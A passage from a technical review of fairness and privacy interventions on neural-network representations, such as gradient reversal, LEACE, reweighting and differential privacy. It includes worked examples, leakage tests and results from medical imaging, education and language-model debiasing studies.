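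Another problem is that the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the others from another. A network could score highly by recognising the collection, in which case the sex of the patients would hardly matter. In the same study, however, networks trained on a single age range were less accurate for patients whose ages were further from that range. The design could therefore detect some losses, at least with single-group training.

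The comparisons between men and women in *REVELIO* are stronger evidence that the loss can be small. Its workload models use signals such as heart activity, sweating and pupil size. In 22 of 24 comparisons, the difference was at most 0.031 in AUC and not significant. Only one of the other two differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The study had fewer than 100 participants, so it could have missed a modest loss, but it would probably have detected one as large as the biggest liver cancer gap.

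Poor results on another group show a failure to generalise only if the model works on the group it was trained on. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues, 2026) reports on models trained on recordings of people holding a long "aaah" sound. According to the abstract, models trained on one sex fail to generalise to the other. But none of the single-sex models did significantly better than chance, even on the sex they were trained on.

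In one age-matched dataset, the speech model trained on men had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 46% on men and 49% on women. Guessing would give about 50%, because half of the speakers had Parkinson's. The model trained on women scored 56% on women and 53% on men. The small size of the training sets may partly explain these scores, since training on both sexes, with twice as many recordings, gave 61% on women, significantly above chance. Even training on the largest dataset didn't produce a result significantly above chance for men.

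If researchers added an intervention to these single-sex models and repeated the cross-test, they would probably find no further loss. That result wouldn't show whether the intervention was harmless, because the models already lacked what it could have removed.

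## How fairness and privacy methods change hidden representations

Where a fairness or privacy method acts determines whether it can remove something the model needs. Gradient reversal and linear erasure change the hidden representation directly to remove one chosen attribute. Other methods change the weight of each training example, the training gradients or the final yes-or-no decision, and affect the representation indirectly or not at all.

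### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal trains the encoder, the final layer and the adversary together. Each has a loss to minimise, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Write L_task for the loss in predicting the disease and L_adv for the adversary's loss in predicting the protected attribute, such as sex. Then:

- the adversary minimises L_adv
- the final layer minimises L_task
- the encoder minimises L_task − λ·L_adv

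The minus sign means the encoder's objective improves when the adversary does worse. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much the adversary's performance counts compared with predicting the disease.

Take a woman with the disease whose hidden representation is (1, 2). Suppose the final layer's weights are 1 and 0.5 and the adversary's are 0 and 1. One training step on this patient works as follows:

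1. Going forwards, the final layer's total is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives a disease score of 0.88. The adversary's total is also 2, so it puts the probability that the patient is a woman at 0.88.
2. Going backwards, the training program computes gradients, which show how much each loss would rise if a given number rose slightly. With the usual loss, the gradient for each entry of the representation is (prediction − truth) × weight. For the disease this gives −0.12 and −0.06, and for sex 0 and −0.12.
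3. A gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary, multiplies the gradients for sex by −λ before they reach the encoder. The encoder therefore receives −0.12 for the first entry and −0.06 + 0.12λ for the second.
4. Every part of the network moves against the gradient it has received. The adversary's own weights get the unreversed gradient, so the adversary keeps improving.

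*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer to help models work on a new type of data. The layer leaves its input unchanged on the forward pass.

The first entry rises for any λ because the adversary does not use it. The second helps predict both the disease and sex, so λ determines whether it rises or falls. It rises at λ = 0.1, stays the same at 0.5 because the two gradients cancel, and falls at 2, the value in the COVID-19 study, even though this makes the disease prediction worse. For a man with the same representation, the reversed gradient would push the second entry up. Over many steps, the representations of men and women become more similar.

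Increasing λ, the weight on the adversarial objective, doesn't reliably hide more demographic information. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to tell positive tweets from negative ones while hiding the tweet author's race. The race labels were inferred from wording and location. A separate attacker could still identify race 56.0% of the time at λ = 1 and 60.2% at λ = 3, compared with 50% by guessing. At λ = 5, the network could no longer tell positive tweets from negative ones.

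Some studies replace the reversal layer with separate updates. In *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias*, Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns et al. (2020) updated the encoder and cancer classifier of a skin lesion network, then only the adversary, then the encoder against the adversary. With λ = 5 for sex, overall AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.72, but training also stopped much earlier than for the baseline, so the fall doesn't show that the network needed information about sex. With λ = 0.5 and a different loss for the adversary, AUC stayed at 0.83. Values of λ can't be compared across studies, because the effect of λ depends on the size of the two losses.

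Researchers discard the adversary after training. Rohanian and colleagues point out that the remaining model has the same number of parameters as the baseline, so a difference in performance can't come from the size of the network.

### Linear erasure

Gradient reversal has to run during training, but linear erasure also works on a finished encoder. The simplest version removes the difference between the group averages. Here are four invented patients with two-entry representations:

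| Patient | Original | Mean difference removed | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (5, 1) | (2, −2) | (4, 0) |
| Woman 2 | (1, 5) | (−2, 2) | (0, 4) |
| Man 1 | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Man 2 | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |

The women's average is (3, 3) and the men's is (1, 1), so the difference is d = (2, 2). To remove this direction, subtract from each representation h the part that lies along d:

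h′ = h − (h·d / d·d) d

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For Woman 1, h·d = 12 and d·d = 8, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 2) = (3, 3) and leaves (2, −2). In the original data, the entries sum to 6 for each woman and 2 for each man, so the rule "woman if the sum is above 4" classifies everyone correctly. After the projection, the sum is 0 for everyone, and both groups have an average of (0, 0).

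*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear model is unable to learn the attribute exactly when both groups have the same average representation. A linear model's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation. Because the usual training losses are convex, replacing a group's outputs with their average never increases the group's average loss. If both groups have the same average representation, a linear model therefore can't do better than giving everyone the same output. If the averages differ, some linear model can do better.

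This doesn't remove all information about sex. In the third column, the women's entries are 2 and −2 and the men's are 1 and −1, so a nonlinear attacker that uses their absolute values can identify everyone's sex correctly. Even the linear rule "woman if the first entry is above 1.5" is right for three of the four patients. The theorem applies only to linear models trained by minimising a convex loss, not to rules picked by hand.

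An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction of its weights, and repeats with a new classifier on what is left. One round isn't enough because several directions can each carry part of the information, but every round also removes a dimension that may contain something useful. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the mean difference once blocked linear prediction of gender from word representations about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the other relationships between words less.

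LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is here a representation and μ is the average over everyone. W rescales the entries so that they have equal variance and no correlation, P picks out the direction associated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the table, LEACE moves each woman by (−1, −1) and each man by (1, 1), so the groups meet at the overall average. The simple projection moved the women by (−3, −3). The rescaling makes no difference here because the example is symmetrical, but it matters when entries are correlated.

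Removing less from a model's representations can preserve more of what the model does. *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from a language model, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of that information. In a test on short biographies, erasing gender lowered accuracy in predicting professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference in recall between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased representations undid much of this fairness gain, bringing the difference back up to 0.158.

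Erasing an attribute damages a model more when the attribute is associated with the disease, because part of the difference between the group averages then comes from the disease. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equalising the averages must then either destroy the linear signal for the disease or leave the attribute linearly detectable among people with the same diagnosis. They tried to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a linear model's AUC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but a nonlinear model's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the medical information was still there, but in a form the linear model couldn't use. When they instead removed the differences between the groups within each diagnosis, the linear model's AUC was 0.865.

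### Less direct methods

Rohanian and colleagues also trained a second private model, which has no adversary that predicts sex. It uses the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each entry of the representation by a small amount ε in whichever direction makes the disease prediction worse:

h′ = h + ε·sign(gradient of L_task)

For the woman with representation (1, 2), the gradient was (−0.12, −0.06). With ε = 0.1, her representation becomes (0.9, 1.9), and her disease score falls from 0.88 to 0.86. In a larger layer with 150 entries and weights averaging 0.1 in size, these shifts would add up, lowering the weighted total by 1.5 and the score to 0.62. Training on an equal mix of the normal and perturbed losses keeps the network from relying on tiny differences across many entries.

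Rohanian and colleagues expected this to make demographic information harder to recover too. But the formula has no term for sex, and a large, stable difference between men and women could remain after small shifts.

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, use it in an audit of models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. An example from group g with outcome y gets a weight proportional to

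P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

where P(g, y) is the share of examples with both. Suppose half the patients in a training set are women, and 10% of the women and 30% of the men have the disease. Sick women make up 5% of the data and get a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 2, while sick men make up 15% and get a weight of 0.67. Both now count for the same total, and knowing a patient's sex no longer helps to predict the disease. The encoder has less reason to pick up sex as a shortcut, but nothing penalises it for doing so.

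Differentially private training limits how much any one patient's record can influence the model. The training program computes a separate gradient for each patient in a batch and clips it, scaling it down to a fixed limit if it is longer. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. The program then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise scaled to the limit, and updates the network. As a result, someone who sees the finished model can learn little about whether a particular patient was in the training data.

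Differential privacy protects individual records rather than characteristics that many people share. If thousands of women have the same blood pattern, their clipped gradients add up and can outweigh the noise. He and colleagues note that differential privacy permits conclusions about a person that follow from statistics about the population.

Changing decision thresholds after training doesn't change the network or its hidden representations. For example, a hospital could flag women at a score of 0.4 and men at 0.5 to give both groups the same recall. This fairness method doesn't keep sex private, because the hospital must know each patient's sex to choose the threshold.

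From most to least direct in their effect on what the encoder keeps, the methods are:

| Method | What it changes | Targets an attribute? | Effect on the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear erasure | The representation | Yes | Deletes chosen directions |
| Gradient reversal | The gradients that reach the encoder | Yes | Penalises whatever helps the adversary |
| Perturbation training | The representation, during training | No | Discourages reliance on small differences |
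| Reweighting | The weight of each example | Yes | Makes the attribute less useful as a shortcut |
| Differentially private training | Each example's gradient | No | Limits traces of individual records |
| Group thresholds | The final decision | Yes | None |

The order in the middle is debatable, since heavy noise can change a representation more than mild reweighting. Measuring AUC in a cross-test would be pointless for group thresholds, because each test set contains only one group and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Rohanian and colleagues thought perturbation training was less likely than gradient reversal to harm particular groups, because it doesn't target any attribute.

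### The leakage test

Researchers check whether an intervention has hidden an attribute by freezing the altered encoder, training a new attacker on its representations and testing the attacker on other people. The attacker has to be new because an adversary or attacker that has not been retrained on the altered encoder can fail even when all the information is still there.

In the example of the four invented patients, an attacker trained on the original representations learns to add the two entries and classify anyone with a sum above 4 as a woman. Suppose an altered encoder flips the sign of the second entry. The women become (5, −1) and (1, −5), with sums of 4 and −4, and the men become (2, 0) and (0, −2), with sums of 2 and −2. The old attacker classifies everyone as a man, and its AUC is 0.5. A new attacker would learn to subtract the second entry from the first, which gives 6 for both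 women and 2 for both men, and so classify everyone correctly. If the final layer also flips the sign of its weight on the second entry, the model's predictions don't change. Rohanian and colleagues trained their attackers on the baseline encoder and reused them on the altered ones, so their low leakage results may have this problem.

Elazar and Goldberg found a similar problem with adversaries trained alongside the encoder. In each of their experiments, the adversary ended up at around 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. They then trained an attacker of the same design on the finished encoder:

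| Network's task | Hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tweet | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score would lead one to expect. This is probably because the encoder only has to beat the current version of the adversary, which it can do by changing how it stores the attribute. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because new attackers also recovered the attribute from the tweets used for training. Using five adversaries together reduced the attacker's accuracy in the first experiment to 54.8%, but no setting stopped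 the leakage in every task.

Even a newly trained attacker can be too weak to find all the demographic information left in a representation. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) used an adversary to remove sex and age from representations of chest CT scans. The AUC of newly trained linear classifiers for sex fell from 0.999 to 0.669. That is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a nonlinear attacker might do better, although the paper describes the demographic information as eliminated.

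He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four image models to hide attributes such as high cheekbones. A linear attacker tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics guarantees. On new photographs, linear attackers had average AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554, while nonlinear attackers reached 0.863 to 0.903.

Recent work tests erasure against several attackers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains three kinds of nonlinear attacker from scratch in addition to its main one. On biographies, these three predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. On one set of tweets, an attacker was about 7 points above that baseline. *LEACE* conjectured that no method could stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless researchers knew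 in detail how the data arose. The newer results show that erasure can defeat much stronger attackers than linear ones, but they don't refute the conjecture because they cover only the attackers tested.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also tests for leakage separately within each class the model predicts. An average over everyone can hide this leakage. In the chest-tube experiment, the attack on the whole population detected the tube no better than guessing from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect it with an AUC of 0.771.

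### An audit of student models

Dang and colleagues checked their adversary differently, by comparing its loss with the loss from guessing. They trained four types of network on two datasets, answers to school mathematics questions and Open University assessments. In each case they compared ordinary training with reweighting and gradient reversal.

An adversary that knows only a group's share p of the students can do no better than predict p for everyone, which gives a loss of

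−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An adversary that predicts group membership only from each group's share of the data has a loss of 0.693 when the two groups are equal in size. For eligibility for free school meals or similar support, the corresponding loss was 0.536, which implies that about 23% of students were eligible. Using 0.693 as the reference would have made an adversary with a loss of 0.536 appear to have learnt something. At λ = 1, the adversary's loss was within 0.005 of 0.536.

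A broken adversary would also stay at chance level, so Dang and colleagues repeated the training with λ = 0.1. The adversary then learnt to predict gender in some networks. In one network, its loss fell to 0.666, compared with 0.692 for guessing. In AKT networks, the adversary stayed at chance level even with λ = 0.1, so the check is less informative for them.

The performance gaps between groups hardly changed. Dang and colleagues measured them with ABROCA, the area between the two groups' curves of recall against false positive rate. The gap by free-meal eligibility was 0.018 to 0.023, depending on the network. With one exception, neither method changed any gap it targeted by more than 0.0015. The exception was AKT on the Open University data, where gradient reversal lowered the gender gap from 0.019 to 0.004, but overall AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711.

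Dang and colleagues suggest that the gaps come from noisier or sparser data for some groups, which changing the representation can't fix. Alternatively, the networks may still encode group membership in a way the adversary missed. Dang and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't train a new attacker afterwards.

### Editing race and gender in language models

Language models also have hidden representations, and researchers can edit them while the model runs. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes the standard way to find a direction for race or gender, which is to take the difference between the average representations of two groups of inputs. The four-patient example uses the same calculation.

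In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models, Gemma and LLaMA, to accept or reject invented applicants whose names suggested their race. They looked for a part of the representation that, when copied from one applicant to another, changed the decision as if the name had changed. In Gemma, the edit that worked best used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. For university admissions, copying this part produced the expected decision up to 85% of the time.

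They then either replaced this part with its average over all applicants or deleted it. To measure bias, they compared decisions for applicants with the same qualifications but different races, on a scale from 0 (always the same decision) to 50. In admissions, averaging reduced Gemma's bias from 13.5 to 5.8, and deletion reduced it to 2.6. In hiring, averaging reduced it from 8.6 to 5.3, but deletion made the model reject every applicant, which counts as zero bias on this scale.

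Deleting 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks. An edit can therefore break a model through its size alone. Averaging is gentler than deleting, for the same reason that LEACE moves groups to the overall average instead of to zero.

The race representation found for admissions also worked for hiring, but not when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions information as a list instead of a paragraph. With the list, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. The bias score also fell, from 9.5 to 3.1, so averaging would look successful if judged by that score alone.

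Bias can also affect a decision through representations of concepts other than demographic group. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction that represents expertise and showed that steering a model along it changes how often the model hires people. The signals that influence hiring differed between demographic groups even where the decisions showed no direct difference. Removing only the direction for race could leave these differences in place.

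## Why removing group information can harm some groups more than others

The case for testing these methods across groups is an argument in five steps:

1. Some features predict both a person's group and the outcome.
2. Hiding the group weakens those features.
3. The resulting loss of performance falls unevenly on the groups.
4. An average over mixed data can conceal the loss.
5. Methods that alter representations therefore need a test across groups.

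The first and fourth steps are hard to dispute. The others depend on the data, above all on whether the outcome is equally common in each group.

### Features that predict both

Many features in medical data vary with sex or age. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, point out that breasts are visible on chest X-rays, photographs of men's skin show more hair on average, and patients' other illnesses vary with sex and age. Outcomes also vary, since baldness is more common in older patients and a heart attack can look different in a woman.

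But a link between sex and the outcome may have nothing to do with the body. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that did better on one sex than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help, nor did altering the parts of the images that differ between the sexes. Researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images, and that the model was using them to predict disease. When researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the model did equally well on both sexes. Hiding sex from this model would have been the wrong remedy, because it could have removed useful anatomical information while leaving the drains and wires in the images.

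### A blood marker with two normal ranges

A hypothetical disease lowers a blood marker by 2 units in both women and men. Healthy women have a value of 13 and healthy men 15, so sick women have 11 and sick men 13. The disease affects 100 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men. A reading of 13 is normal for a woman but a sign of disease in a man. A model that can infer sex from the other blood results still classifies everyone correctly.

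Suppose an intervention removes those other signs of sex but keeps the marker. Of the 1,200 patients with a reading of 13, 900 are healthy women and 300 are sick men, so the best guess for all of them is "healthy". The model now misses every sick man but still makes no mistakes about women.

Sex isn't fully hidden yet, because everyone with a value of 11 is a woman and everyone with a value of 15 is a man. A representation is independent of sex when each value is equally common in men and women. An encoder that receives the patient's sex can get close to this by subtracting the normal value for that sex, so that 0 means healthy and −2 means sick for everyone. If the disease were equally common in both sexes, this adjusted value would be independent of sex and would predict the disease perfectly. Different normal ranges alone therefore don't make hiding sex harmful.

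In the example, though, the disease is three times as common in men, so three quarters of the patients at −2 are men. To hide sex, the encoder has to give the value −2 to the same share of each sex, and it can choose that share in different ways:

| What the model can use | Sick women found (of 100) | Healthy women flagged (of 900) | Sick men found (of 300) | Error rate, women | Error rate, men |
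|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and sex | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Marker, other signs of sex removed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Independent of sex, 10% at −2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Independent of sex, 20% at −2 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Independent of sex, 30% at −2 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0.20 | 0 |

The model never flags a healthy man. All three independent representations lead to 200 mistakes, so overall accuracy is always 90%. At 10%, all the mistakes are missed diagnoses among men. At 30%, they are all false alarms among women, and at 20%, men and women have equal error rates. Hiding sex makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable here, but it doesn't determine which group is affected.

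### Zhao and Gordon's bound

No method can do better than 200 mistakes in this example. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this for any model that flags the same share of both groups, a condition called demographic parity. A representation that is independent of sex guarantees demographic parity, whatever final layer someone builds on it. The theorem uses each group's base rate, meaning the share of the group with the outcome:

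error rate of men + error rate of women ≥ |base rate of men − base rate of women|

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women are sick, and a model flags the same share q of each group. However well it chooses whom to flag, it must misclassify at least |0.30 − q| of men and |0.10 − q| of women. These two minimums add up to at least 0.20 for any q, so at least one group must have an error rate of 0.10 or more.

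The bound is looser when group information is only partly hidden. If the shares of men and women who are flagged may differ by up to 0.05, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.15.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a related result about features. Suppose some feature is present in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, whatever their sex. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it carries no information about sex. Among all patients, 31% of men and 17% of women have it, simply because more men are sick. The difference of 0.14 is the product of two numbers:

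(0.30 − 0.10) × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.14

The first bracket is the difference in base rates and the second is the feature's predictive signal. If the base rates differ, the product is zero only when the signal is zero. Features that hide sex both among all patients and within each diagnosis therefore can't predict the disease. Smola and Smola also show how to trade some of the signal for a smaller difference between the sexes. Replacing the feature with a constant for a random half of patients halves both, reducing the difference to 0.07 and the signal to 0.35.

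Neither theorem predicts what a given intervention will do in practice. Zhao and Gordon's bound concerns error rates, so it doesn't directly limit AUC, and it doesn't require any additional errors when a model's ordinary errors already exceed it. In their own experiment, they trained networks on 1994 US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. The bound is therefore 0.197, but the baseline network's error rates already summed to 0.275. In principle, adversarial training could have hidden people's sex without adding any errors.

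That isn't what happened. Zhao and Gordon report the sum and the difference of the two groups' error rates, which together give the rate for each group:

| Weight of the adversary | Error rate, men | Error rate, women | Error rate, everyone | Difference in share predicted to be high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.195 | 0.080 | 0.157 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.081 | 0.159 | 0.190 |
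| 1 | 0.196 | 0.090 | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.201 | 0.095 | 0.166 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.236 | 0.124 | 0.201 | 0.028 |

Between the baseline and a weight of 5, the overall error rate rose by less than one percentage point, but women's error rate rose by about 18% relative to the baseline, compared with about 3% for men. At a weight of 50, the network was wrong about 12.4% of women, more than the 11.3% it would have gotten wrong by predicting that no woman earned $50,000. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 also barely improved parity, so most of the accuracy lost in that step was lost unnecessarily.

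### How the average conceals a loss

A small group's loss of accuracy barely affects the overall error rate. Training can also make that loss larger, because it usually minimises the average error across everyone. Suppose the blood-marker data contain 1,000 men, 300 of them sick, and only 100 women, 10 of them sick. If the network gives 10% of each sex the value −2, it misses 200 sick men. If it gives 30% of each sex that value, it raises 20 false alarms among women and makes no other mistakes. A network that minimises total errors will therefore use 30%. The overall error rate is then 1.8%, but the rate for women is 20%. Reporting the error rate for each sex would reveal these false alarms without a cross-test.

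### Levelling down

Interventions can also make groups more equal by worsening results for the better-off group without helping the other, which critics call levelling down. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) say that methods for equalising groups often do this and sometimes worsen results for every group. They consider this probably unacceptable in medical diagnosis. In the census networks, the error rate rose by about four percentage points for both sexes from the baseline to a weight of 50, and the difference between them barely changed (0.115 to 0.112).

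Smola and Smola's experiments suggest why levelling down is hard to avoid when the goal is equal recall and equal false positive rates. For each group, they measured a model's signal as recall minus the false positive rate. Say the best achievable signal is 0.9 for women and 0.7 for men. If both rates have to be equal, the signals have to be equal too, and since the men's can't exceed 0.7, the women's has to fall. In three datasets on income and reoffending, each split in ten ways, the best model with equal rates always kept the full signal for the group that was harder to predict and reduced it only for the easier group.

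The loss here falls on the group that was doing better. Someone who cares only about the worst-off group may not object, but a patient in the other group would, because the hospital now makes fewer correct diagnoses for that group without improving anyone else's.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses a different goal, equal overall error rates. Unlike demographic parity, this goal allows a perfect model when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon prove that hiding the group can help reach it if the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups and the outcomes contain little noise. The blood marker fails the first condition because its best cut-off depends on sex.

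### When hiding a group can help

Jones and colleagues ask whether hiding group information from a model can ever improve its performance. They split the model's input into features that the disease causes and features that the protected attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion's appearance and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call hiding "effective" if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and "harmless" if it discards nothing useful for predicting the disease.

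Some researchers argue that, when the test patients resemble the training patients, removing information about skin colour either makes predictions worse or does nothing. It makes them worse if skin colour helps to predict the disease even when the look of the lesion is known. If skin colour doesn't help, a well-trained baseline model already ignores it, so there is nothing to remove.

The adjusted blood marker is an exception. The proof assumes that a representation which hides sex can't depend on any feature that sex causes, but the encoder needs those features to subtract the right normal value. When the disease is equally common in both sexes, the adjusted marker hides sex without hurting performance. The argument also assumes ideal training on unlimited data. Jones and colleagues accept that with too little data, hiding an attribute might help by limiting what the network can learn.

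Their experiments still support the conclusion for ordinary medical images. They trained 660 networks on five collections of chest X-rays, skin lesion images and retinal photographs, covering 11 combinations of collection and protected attribute. When training and test patients came from the same collection, adversarial training lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in every combination. Accuracy fell most where the attribute was hardest to detect from the images. Jones and colleagues suggest that signs of the attribute and signs of disease are harder to separate in those cases, so removing one damages the other.

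The picture changes if the training data contain a misleading pattern that is absent later. Jones and colleagues created such patterns by corrupting the data of one group, such as women or non-white patients, and testing on clean data. They did this in three ways:

- They reduced the sharpness of half the images of sick people in the group.
- They removed half of the group's sick people from the data.
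- They labelled half of the group's sick people as healthy.

With the less sharp images, adversarial training raised accuracy for the affected group if the attribute was easy to detect. It helped little with the other two corruptions. When the attribute was hard to detect, adversarial training substantially reduced accuracy for both groups.

This is the best evidence that hiding group information doesn't necessarily remove medical information. A network that relies on a misleading marker may do better on new patients once the marker is hidden. The evidence is limited because the researchers planted the patterns themselves. A hospital rarely knows which patterns in its own data are misleading, and if it had clean data to check them against, it could train on that data instead.

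### New populations

Hiding where the data came from can also make a model worse on people unlike those it learnt from. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show this with a small example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. In one population, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. In the other, the inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies everyone in both populations correctly.

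Suppose an encoder adds 1 to every input from the first population and subtracts 1 from every input from the second. Both populations are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no adversary could tell them apart. But the positives are above 0.5 in the first population and below 0.5 in the second. Any rule that classifies a value correctly for one population gets it wrong for the other, so the rule's error rates on the two populations always sum to 1.

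Half of each population is positive, so this failure can occur even when base rates are equal. It occurs only if researchers have outcomes for just one population, because training with outcomes for both would penalise an encoder that matched positives with negatives. With outcomes for only one, researchers would find that group membership was perfectly hidden and that the model was perfectly accurate on that population, while it was wrong about everyone in the other. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise warns that removing information to make populations match can introduce an error that researchers can't observe.

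Zhao and colleagues then used gradient reversal on three collections of digit images, training on one and adapting to another. In four pairings, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the original collection kept improving. The collections contained different proportions of each digit. The theory predicts a loss when these proportions differ, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

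Zhang and colleagues compared training methods by testing the resulting models on chest X-rays from a new hospital, and found that none was consistently better than ordinary training. When they changed the data so that disease rates differed by gender, no method produced a fairer model without lowering overall performance.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, report better results for adversaries. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives. Two of the alternatives used an adversary to hide age, race, sex, or race and sex together. For most tasks, they measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the share of cases missed.

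With ordinary training to detect an enlarged heart, this share differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Adversarial training could close the gap while keeping the overall AUC similar. The results were much the same when Yang and colleagues judged each network by the AUC of its worst-performing group, so adversarial training seems to have done little or no harm here. Jones and colleagues may have found more harm because they chose settings at which the adversary did no better than chance, whereas Yang and colleagues tried 12 settings per method and looked for the best compromises.

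However, AUC doesn't capture everything that changed. The fairer networks had lower average precision and F1 scores when identifying X-rays with no abnormality. How closely their output scores matched the true rates of disease also varied more between groups.

Yang and colleagues next tested the networks on X-rays from other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. But across 42 test settings, one of the adversarial methods had the smallest average gaps between groups. This supports the idea that hiding a misleading marker can improve transfer, at least for fairness.

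A smaller gap between groups doesn't show that the model performs as well as before for every group. The gap can also shrink through levelling down, where the model gets worse for the group it served better, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They considered only networks whose overall AUC in Boston was within 5% of the best baseline model's, but a small group could have lost much more than that.

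The intervention doesn't always cause the loss at a new hospital either. One of the baseline networks, trained on X-rays from Stanford, wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate on Stanford images. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Schrouff and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model for skin conditions, which was about equally accurate at all adult ages on its original data. On data from elsewhere, its top three predictions included the correct condition for 82% of patients aged 18 to 29 but only 69% of those aged 65 to 89.

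### Speech recognition and image augmentation

Gender-invariant training has also done well outside medicine. In *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) adapted Whisper, a speech recognition model, to a new collection of recordings in four ways. The first was plain further training, the second rebalanced the speakers in the data, and the third added gender-swapped recordings. The fourth added a training objective that encourages the same representations for male and female speakers.

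The method that was fairest on the original collection was the least fair on the three other collections tested. The gender-invariant objective improved fairness on all of them with minimal loss of accuracy, and rebalancing also worked fairly well. The training data still contained both genders, so this wasn't a cross-test.

*Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation, which alters the training images, made race and other demographic attributes harder to detect from medical images and improved fairness. Augmentation doesn't have to target any attribute, so it may avoid some of the damage that an adversary can do.

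### Differentially private training

Private training can harm some groups more than others, even though it doesn't target an attribute either. It clips each patient's gradient and adds random noise to the sum, and both steps can weaken what the network learns from a small group.

In a hypothetical batch of 90 men and 10 women, the noise added to the summed gradient has a typical size of 5. If a pattern occurs only in men and each man's gradient pushes a weight up by 0.5, the total push is 45, nine times the noise. If a pattern occurs only in women and each woman's gradient pushes just as hard, the total is 5, no larger than the noise. The noise partly averages out over many batches, but the women's pattern needs far more batches to stand out.

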